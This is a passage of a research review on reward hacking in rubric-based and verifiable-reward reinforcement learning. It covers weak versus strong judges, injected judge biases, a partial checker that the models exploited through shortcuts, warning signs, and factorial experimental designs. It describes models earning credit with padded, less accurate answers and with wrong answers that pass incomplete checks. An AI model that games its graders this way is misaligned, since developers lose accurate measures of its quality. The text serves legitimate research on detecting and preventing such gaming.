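Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong judge on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that the judge marked as met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with each judge in each subject, using the same settings. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models applied the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

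Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the credits the model had just begun to receive on individual criteria were rejected by all three panel members.

| Prompts | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
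| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rejection rates cover only verdicts that had just changed in the model's favour, which is probably why they are much higher than the judges' overall error rates. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off, but the two scores stayed close together with the strong judge.

The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost 25% of its gain over the untrained model. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Both models trained on the same medical questions and rubrics, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference. Each set-up was run only once, but versions of the model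 with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in rejected credits under the weak judge.

The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but about a seventh as often. Both gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted related points in place of the required ones.

Problems remained with the strong judge because the rubrics were incomplete. In medicine, panel members preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, while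 less than 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. The judge could therefore apply the rubric almost perfectly and still encourage long answers with more mistakes, which is a failure of coverage rather than grader error.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar rise and fall with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the withheld judge. On difficult HealthBench questions, the withheld judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the withheld judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

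The gap between two judges' scores proves little by itself, since one judge may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on whether each judge's scores rise or fall. A judge that always scores ten points too low cannot, for that reason alone, show falling scores while the other judge's scores rise. The researchers acknowledge that the withheld judge's errors could also change as the model's writing changes.

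Their remedy keeps the weak judge but leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model cannot rely on the same criterion every time. When they left out about half the criteria, the average withheld score late in training on science rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. The damage therefore depends on both which judge developers choose and how they use it.

### Adding one known bias

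GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so the comparison between them cannot show which of the weak judge's faults did the harm. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed that adds a single fault to an otherwise unchanged judge. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 if it does not. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The researchers could follow the clean score separately and see when the model began to pursue the bonus instead.

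They tried four features: particular words, good wishes to the reader, self-praise and a certain format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two data sets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the model didn't exploit the bonus during training, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of response.

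When hacking began seemed to depend on whether the feature tended to accompany good responses early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses. If it appears in 20% of successful responses and 10% of the others, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means that ordinary training already favours the feature. Hacking began at steps 460 and 478 in the two runs with ratios below 0.6, and at steps 68 and 116 in the two with ratios above 1. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a model has to produce a feature before it can learn that the feature increases its reward.

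The same bonus could therefore do harm early, late or not at all, depending on the task. The effect on quality also varied with the type of bonus. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean judge raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With a bonus for particular words, the trained model scored 44.4, still higher than the untrained model. Some of the affected models lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, so the problem might not show up on a general chat test.

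The biases are simpler than those of real judges, and the "clean" judge is a language model with unknown faults. The testbed still provides better evidence of cause than comparing two different judges, because the researchers changed only one known thing.

### A checker that sees part of the answer

Reward hacking can occur without a language-model judge. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a small model learned to transform strings of digits according to given rules. Every problem had one right answer, but the training checker tested only the end of the answer. Each prompt also contained a shortcut that gave a wrong answer but passed this partial check. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers showed the model examples of both correct solutions and the shortcut.

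After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test problems, up from 69.5%. Over the same period, correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five training runs.

The arithmetic is simple. If $p$ is the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, correctness is $p(1-q)$, since this checker never rejected a right answer. At the start, $q$ was 56.2%, and at the end it was 97.8%:

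$$0.695\times(1-0.562)\approx 0.304,\qquad 0.994\times(1-0.978)\approx 0.022.$$

Correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing $q$ exceeds the gain from a growing $p$:

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

Moya and colleagues show that the process can be self-reinforcing, because each update tends to strengthen shortcuts more when they make up a larger share of accepted responses.

Youden's index, $J$, fell during training, as in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. It was about 0.44 at the start, when the checker accepted about 56% of wrong answers, and close to zero at the end, when it accepted more than 99% of them.

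The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers supplied the shortcut and taught the model to use it. The same paper also proves a more general result about detection. Suppose a checker accepts responses A and B. The rewards and updates are identical whether both are right, only A is, or only B is, so even a complete record of the training run cannot show which case is true without further information about correctness.

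A warning sign can still be useful in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how likely their model's responses were with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference closely tracked the panel's score in all four of their runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and computing it required no outside judge. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns guarantees for every possible pattern of errors, because the warning sign was shown to work only for two judges and two subjects.

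Moya and colleagues found that a little more information was enough to make most responses correct in their task. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted responses against the full answer and used the results to steer the updates away from accepted errors, correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted response. The run that ended at 2.2% used the same problems, starting model and partial checker.

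### Twelve judges compared

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, using up to twelve judges, and had three frontier models grade the results. Three of the researchers also ran the experiments that flipped rewards for whole groups.

F1 measures how well a judge agrees with the frontier models. Here it is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the judge's accepted criteria that the frontier model also accepts, and the share of the frontier model's accepted criteria that the judge also accepts. A perfect match gives 1. The table shows some of the results on difficult HealthBench questions.

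| Training judge | F1 | Final score, 8B model | Final score, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | Not available |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

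Judges with different F1 scores often produced similar models. Gemma 4 26B had lower agreement than the larger Gemma model, but models trained with either judge performed equally well. Across all three subjects, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one percentage point below the best result. At recorded prices, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 graded tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model was trained with Opus as its judge, so how well one would have performed is unknown.

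Training with a very weak judge, LFM2 24B, left the 1.7-billion-parameter model below its starting score, and the trained model's average response on HealthBench shrank to about one token. The 8-billion-parameter model still improved with the same judge, so the harm also depends on the model being trained.

Agreement is more informative than the paper's title suggests. Based on the published figures, the correlation between F1 and the larger model's final score on the difficult questions is about 0.82 across eleven of the judges. Including the twelfth judge, Qwen3 8B, lowers the correlation to about 0.27. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge failed for all three model sizes despite its respectable F1, and Plesner and colleagues could not establish why. Agreement thus predicted results fairly well on average but did not predict the worst failure with the larger models.

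### Why accuracy does not settle the outcome

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak-judge model kept three-quarters of its gain on HealthBench even after its decline, so training with a weak judge was still better than no training. The length of training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The HealthBench runs with twelve judges lasted about 100 steps, whereas scores peaked around steps 200 and 240 in the two studies that found a decline. However, steps are not directly comparable across studies. Plesner and colleagues used a learning rate five times that of Yang and colleagues, so their models may have changed more per step.

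A second reason is that GRPO uses only differences within a group of responses. Suppose four responses meet 2, 4, 5 and 7 of ten criteria. One judge wrongly credits every response with two extra criteria, making the totals 4, 6, 7 and 9. It makes eight mistakes in 40 verdicts, but the advantages are the same as with a perfect judge. Another judge wrongly credits only the worst response, with three extra criteria, making the totals 5, 4, 5 and 7. It makes only three mistakes but gives a worse training signal, because the worst response now ties for second place.

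F1 also measures a judge only on a fixed set of responses. In this study, those responses came from a model before training, so F1 may not reflect flaws in the judge that the model later learns to exploit. Plesner and colleagues did not test for such exploitation.

The final scores also could not reveal faults in the rubrics, because the frontier judges used rubrics too. In the legal and financial runs, responses grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. Some of the added text may have been useful detail, and some may have been padding like that in the medical answers that judges without a rubric disliked. A better-matching judge would not distinguish useful detail from padding if the rubric ignored the difference.

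Finally, a replacement judge may differ from the original in more than accuracy. It may be more lenient, prefer longer answers, score less consistently or fail to return a verdict more often. In an initial screening, Qwen3 8B gave no verdict on 8.2% of criteria, while LFM2 24B always gave one. The missing verdicts may or may not have caused the failed runs, but F1 alone could not reveal them. Agreement figures also depend on how researchers use the judge. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference on 92% of criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' study and on 82–83% of HealthBench criteria in Plesner and colleagues' study. The two studies used different responses, rubrics and reference judges.

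## What each design can show

Training runs on mathematics and writing can help answer two questions. A developer who wants to train a model on short stories may ask how much it will improve with an ordinary reward model, outputs of typical story length, and what it learned about fiction in pretraining. A researcher may ask how much more it would improve if the reward were verifiable and everything else stayed the same.

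Earlier writing runs help with the developer's question even if nobody knows what caused their results. If similar models gained 3 to 5 points from similar training, the next one will probably gain about 4. The researcher's question requires runs that vary the reward separately from the other factors. A developer who is considering paying for a better grader faces the researcher's question too, because the earlier runs only show what happened with the old grader.

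### The case for comparing whole domains

Cross-domain comparisons are useful for forecasting as long as each task keeps its usual combination of features. Stories, for example, are long, have no answer key, and leave readers disagreeing about them. An estimate of verifiability's effect with length and pretraining held fixed may describe a situation that no developer will ever face. But developers often change some of a task's features. Jiang and colleagues built keyword checks for chat prompts, which usually come with a reward model, and no one could have predicted the result from a comparison of the old combinations.

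A second defence is that results from one task family may not carry over to fiction or policy advice. The experiments by Yin and colleagues are good evidence for this worry, since the effect of changing the reward depended on the prompts.

Results can differ even within a family. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a full description of how ten yes-or-no variables affect each other and asked for a probability. The questions were about what observing one variable reveals about another, what happens if somebody sets a variable, or what would have happened otherwise. The same program checked all the answers. When the training and test questions were of the same type, RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning on the first two types for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter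 model, and on the "what would have happened" questions at every size.

An effect measured on programming tasks may not be the same for fiction. Similarly, a comparison of mathematics with short stories may not apply to policy advice, which differs from both. The remedy is to repeat the controlled experiment in the domain of interest.

The third defence is that an artificially weakened checker may not resemble human disagreement. This is a strong objection to using random errors as a model of literary taste. Flipping 20% of test results doesn't change which answers are correct, whereas two readers who disagree about a story may both be right. Spangher and colleagues found that the part of people's preferences that programs and rubrics miss tends to be larger where more people take part in the judgment (correlation 0.46). Their full model could predict this part from the text, so it is not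 just random error.

The objection to artificial noise applies less to experiments with real judges, whose errors depend on what they read. Researchers could also study disagreement directly by having several people rate the readability of the same programs, then training one model on a single person's ratings and another on the average. Although artificial noise has faults, the gap between mathematics and writing still does not measure verifiability.

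### Improving cross-domain studies

Researchers who can't cross all the factors can still make a cross-domain study more informative, for example by including many domains and measuring the properties that might matter. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in four simulated environments: an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory. They tested each agent in the environments it had not trained in. Agents trained in the laboratory and the puzzle did best. Both environments required many steps and gave the agent a lot of text to read at each step.

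The four environments differ in many other ways, and Liu and colleagues concede that comparing them may not isolate the causes. They therefore added irrelevant text to what the agents read, leaving the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. In the runs that started from a model trained on demonstrations, this raised average success in the other environments by 6% to 33%, depending on which environment the agent had trained in. This is much better evidence than the original ranking because only the text changed.

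A similar study of verifiability could use the 42 tasks that Spangher and colleagues scored. The researcher would train on each task and see whether the gain rises with the score. One difficulty is that the more verifiable tasks may also be the more familiar ones. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, calls this partial confounding and gives the example of predicting students' grades from their parents' education and income, which tend to go together. If two such properties have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by

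$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, this factor is about 5.3, so the study would need about five times as many tasks for the same precision. Adding prompts to the existing tasks would not help much.

Another remedy is to run a random-reward control in every domain. For a judge, the researcher can shuffle its scores among the responses in each group, which keeps the scores but removes their information about quality. Matching domains by starting accuracy is a poor substitute. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints that both began at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. With the same rewards for correct answers, one checkpoint reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Subtracting the random-reward gain doesn't fully correct for pretraining either, since a model that knows more may also learn more from accurate rewards.

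Testing several base models shows whether a result depends on one model's prior training. When Wu and colleagues trained models with correct rewards on newly generated arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed its best result from 16 attempts before training, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) has a more surprising result for DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that generates code by refining a whole draft instead of writing one token after another. DiffuCoder scored 67.1 on HumanEval when its training reward came from a program that looks for defects without running the code, and 53.9 when the reward came from test results. On MBPP the difference was only 0.9 points. A result from one unusual model is not enough to conclude that tests make poor rewards. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026)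 is a better template because it combines several base models with two algorithms and several test-based rewards.

The most useful remedy is to make the same change of reward in every domain, as Yin and colleagues did with mathematics and web prompts. Plesner and colleagues did something similar when they compared cheap and expensive judges in medicine, law and finance. However, some of their runs, including some with Grok 4.20 as the judge, never finished because of cost or unreliable access, so the set of judges differed between domains. Averaging over only the finished runs could again mix the effect of the judge with that of the domain.

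### Eight cells for programming

Programming suits a fully crossed design because thorough tests can score the finished model in every cell, including cells where a judge supplied the training reward. The design below has three factors with two levels each.

| Cell | Training reward | Output | Programming language | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact tests | Short | Familiar | A |
| 2 | Exact tests | Short | Newly invented | B |
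| 3 | Exact tests | Long | Familiar | B |
| 4 | Exact tests | Long | Newly invented | A |
| 5 | Judge without tests | Short | Familiar | B |
| 6 | Judge without tests | Short | Newly invented | A |
| 7 | Judge without tests | Long | Familiar | A |
| 8 | Judge without tests | Long | Newly invented | B |

The main effect of the reward, $R$, is the average result in cells 1–4 minus the average in cells 5–8. The main effects of length, $L$ (short minus long), and familiarity, $F$ (familiar minus new), are calculated the same way.

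The usual comparison of mathematics with writing resembles a study that runs only cells 1 and 8. These are opposite corners of the design, where all three factors differ. If $y_1$ and $y_8$ are the results, then

$$y_1-y_8=R+L+F+RLF,$$

where $RLF$ is the interaction of all three factors. A gap of 20 points could come from 2 points for the reward, 3 for length and 15 for familiarity, or from 15, 3 and 2. More runs of the same two cells would leave the three main effects inseparable.

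### What half the cells can show

Four cells are enough to keep the main effects apart from each other. In half A, each level of each factor appears twice, and every pair of levels from two different factors appears once. The estimated effect of the reward is

$$\hat R=\frac{y_1+y_4}{2}-\frac{y_6+y_7}{2}.$$

Length and familiarity are now balanced between the test cells and the judge cells, because each group includes one short output, one long output, one familiar language and one new language.

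Running only half the combinations mixes interactions between two factors into the main effects, which statisticians call aliasing. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, shows that each main effect in this type of design is mixed with the interaction of the other two factors. $\hat R$ therefore estimates $R+LF$, and the half design is safe only if such interactions are small.

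That assumption is doubtful here because writing long outputs in a new language may be much harder than the separate effects of length and language would suggest. In half A, this combination occurs only in cell 4, which uses exact tests. Any extra difficulty would therefore be mistaken for an effect of the tests, making them look worse than they are.

An industrial example from Rocke shows how large the error can be. The Swedish manufacturer SKF tested bearings with standard and modified versions of three features, including the cage that holds the balls. Across all eight tests, changing the cage added 7.75 hours to the average life. The four tests that correspond to half A would have shown a gain of 48 hours, and the other four a loss of 32.5 hours. The other two features worked far better together than separately, and in each half, this interaction was mixed into the estimate for the cage.

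Aliasing is less of a problem with more factors. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each. Each main effect was mixed only with the interaction among the other four changes, and interactions of so many factors are often small. One change, an attention gate, lowered prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the original model, but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. Testing each change only on the original model would have missed this. Sengupta also notes that a second seed measures random variation but doesn't remove aliasing, because every repetition contains the same mixture of effects.

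### Choosing the levels

The labels in the table do not fully specify the designs. *CodeScaler* (2026) shows that a judge without tests is feasible, using a reward model that scores code without running it. The paper notes, however, that earlier attempts often suffered from unstable training and reward hacking. For this design, the judge should return pass or fail, as the tests do, so that the reward scale stays the same. The design should also specify whether the judge can read the tests. The judges in the noise study by Plesner and colleagues could read them, which isolates the effect of running the code, whereas hiding the tests also takes information away from the judge.

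Familiarity is harder to change without changing difficulty. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five obscure programming languages with 340 to more than 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, but their designers made them hard to use on purpose. A researcher could instead invent a language that keeps Python's operations but changes their names and the grammar. A small program could translate code in this language into Python and run the same tests, and the prompts for both languages could include manuals of the same length.

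The judge would also be new to this language. If it makes more mistakes there, exact tests will have a larger advantage in the new language, even if the trained model's familiarity with the language doesn't affect how it learns from either reward. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing or training a judge that is about equally accurate in both languages.

An experiment could vary length by having the model write each program immediately in the short cells and after a plan of several thousand tokens in the long cells, keeping the problems and the graded part the same. The plan may help the model, so the length effect would include any benefit of extra reasoning. Asking for longer programs would avoid this but would usually require harder problems.

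Finally, the model needs some early successes in every cell. The 3-billion-parameter models that Lu and colleagues trained could not do the required reasoning before or after RLVR. In the agent study, success in the science laboratory stayed near zero even after long reinforcement learning, unless the researchers first trained the model on expert demonstrations. If the model never solves a problem in the new language, the results from cells 2 and 4 can't show the value of exact tests. Easier problems would help, and so would a few worked examples in every cell, though the examples would also make the new language more familiar to the model.

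### Cost and precision

The noise study by Plesner and colleagues gives figures for a rough budget. Each run took about 64 hours on an H100, a type of graphics processor (GPU), or the equivalent spread over several of them. The final scores of four clean runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. Five seeds in each of the eight cells make 40 runs and about 2,560 GPU-hours. Every main effect compares 20 runs with 20 others, so its standard error is

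$$0.013\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}}\approx 0.0041,$$

or about 0.4 points. A 95% interval would extend about 0.8 points in each direction.

| Plan | Runs | H100-hours | Standard error of a main effect | Main effects mixed with two-factor interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells, five seeds each | 20 | 1,280 | 0.58 points | Yes |
| Four cells, ten seeds each | 40 | 2,560 | 0.41 points | Yes |
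| Eight cells, five seeds each | 40 | 2,560 | 0.41 points | No |

With a total of 40 runs, using only half the cells is no more precise than using all of them, so the full design is better unless each cell takes a lot of work to set up. The full design can also estimate interactions, though less precisely than main effects. For example, the difference between the reward's effect in the familiar language and its effect in the new one has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

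The compute budget is modest by the standards of published work. The comparison of judges in medicine, law and finance used more than 11,000 H100-hours. A smaller model would need less compute. The 4-billion-parameter runs by Yin and colleagues each took 2.6 to 3.4 hours on eight GPUs of another type, so 40 such runs would take roughly 830 to 1,090 GPU-hours. Long outputs would increase that figure, and the judge also needs computing time.

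The 0.4 points cover only seed variation, and even that estimate is uncertain because it comes from only four runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.007 and 0.048, and it may be larger in the judge cells. Sengupta's study shows the value of measuring variation with repeated runs, since an earlier estimate from a single set of runs was about six times too high.

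The noise study had only 90 validation problems, and more seeds would not make up for that either. At a score of 89%, if each problem counted as simply right or wrong, the choice of problems alone would give a standard error of about 3.3 points. Testing all the models on the same problems cancels some of this error, but a thousand problems would be safer and would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

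The same limit applies to the judge, the base model and the invented language. Using a different invented language for each of the five seeds would improve the design without adding runs, because the variation between runs would then include some of the variation between languages.

### What to record besides accuracy

To catch reward hacking, researchers should log both the training reward and the trusted-test score for the same responses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes mathematics runs in which the training reward rose sharply while the best test results were hardly better than with a rule-based checker.

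The judge's false positive and false negative rates are worth measuring in every cell, both during training and on a fixed pool of responses. Every judge scores the same responses in the fixed pool, so differences in the quality of the trained models' programs don't affect the comparison between judges.

Researchers should also record output length, the share of responses that hit the token limit, and the share with no usable code. In the noise study, the surviving records were too coarse to distinguish learning to finish a program from learning to write a correct one. Accuracy with one attempt and accuracy with many attempts can diverge, so it is useful to measure both at checkpoints chosen before training starts. Picking each run's best checkpoint afterwards would favour the runs whose scores fluctuate most.
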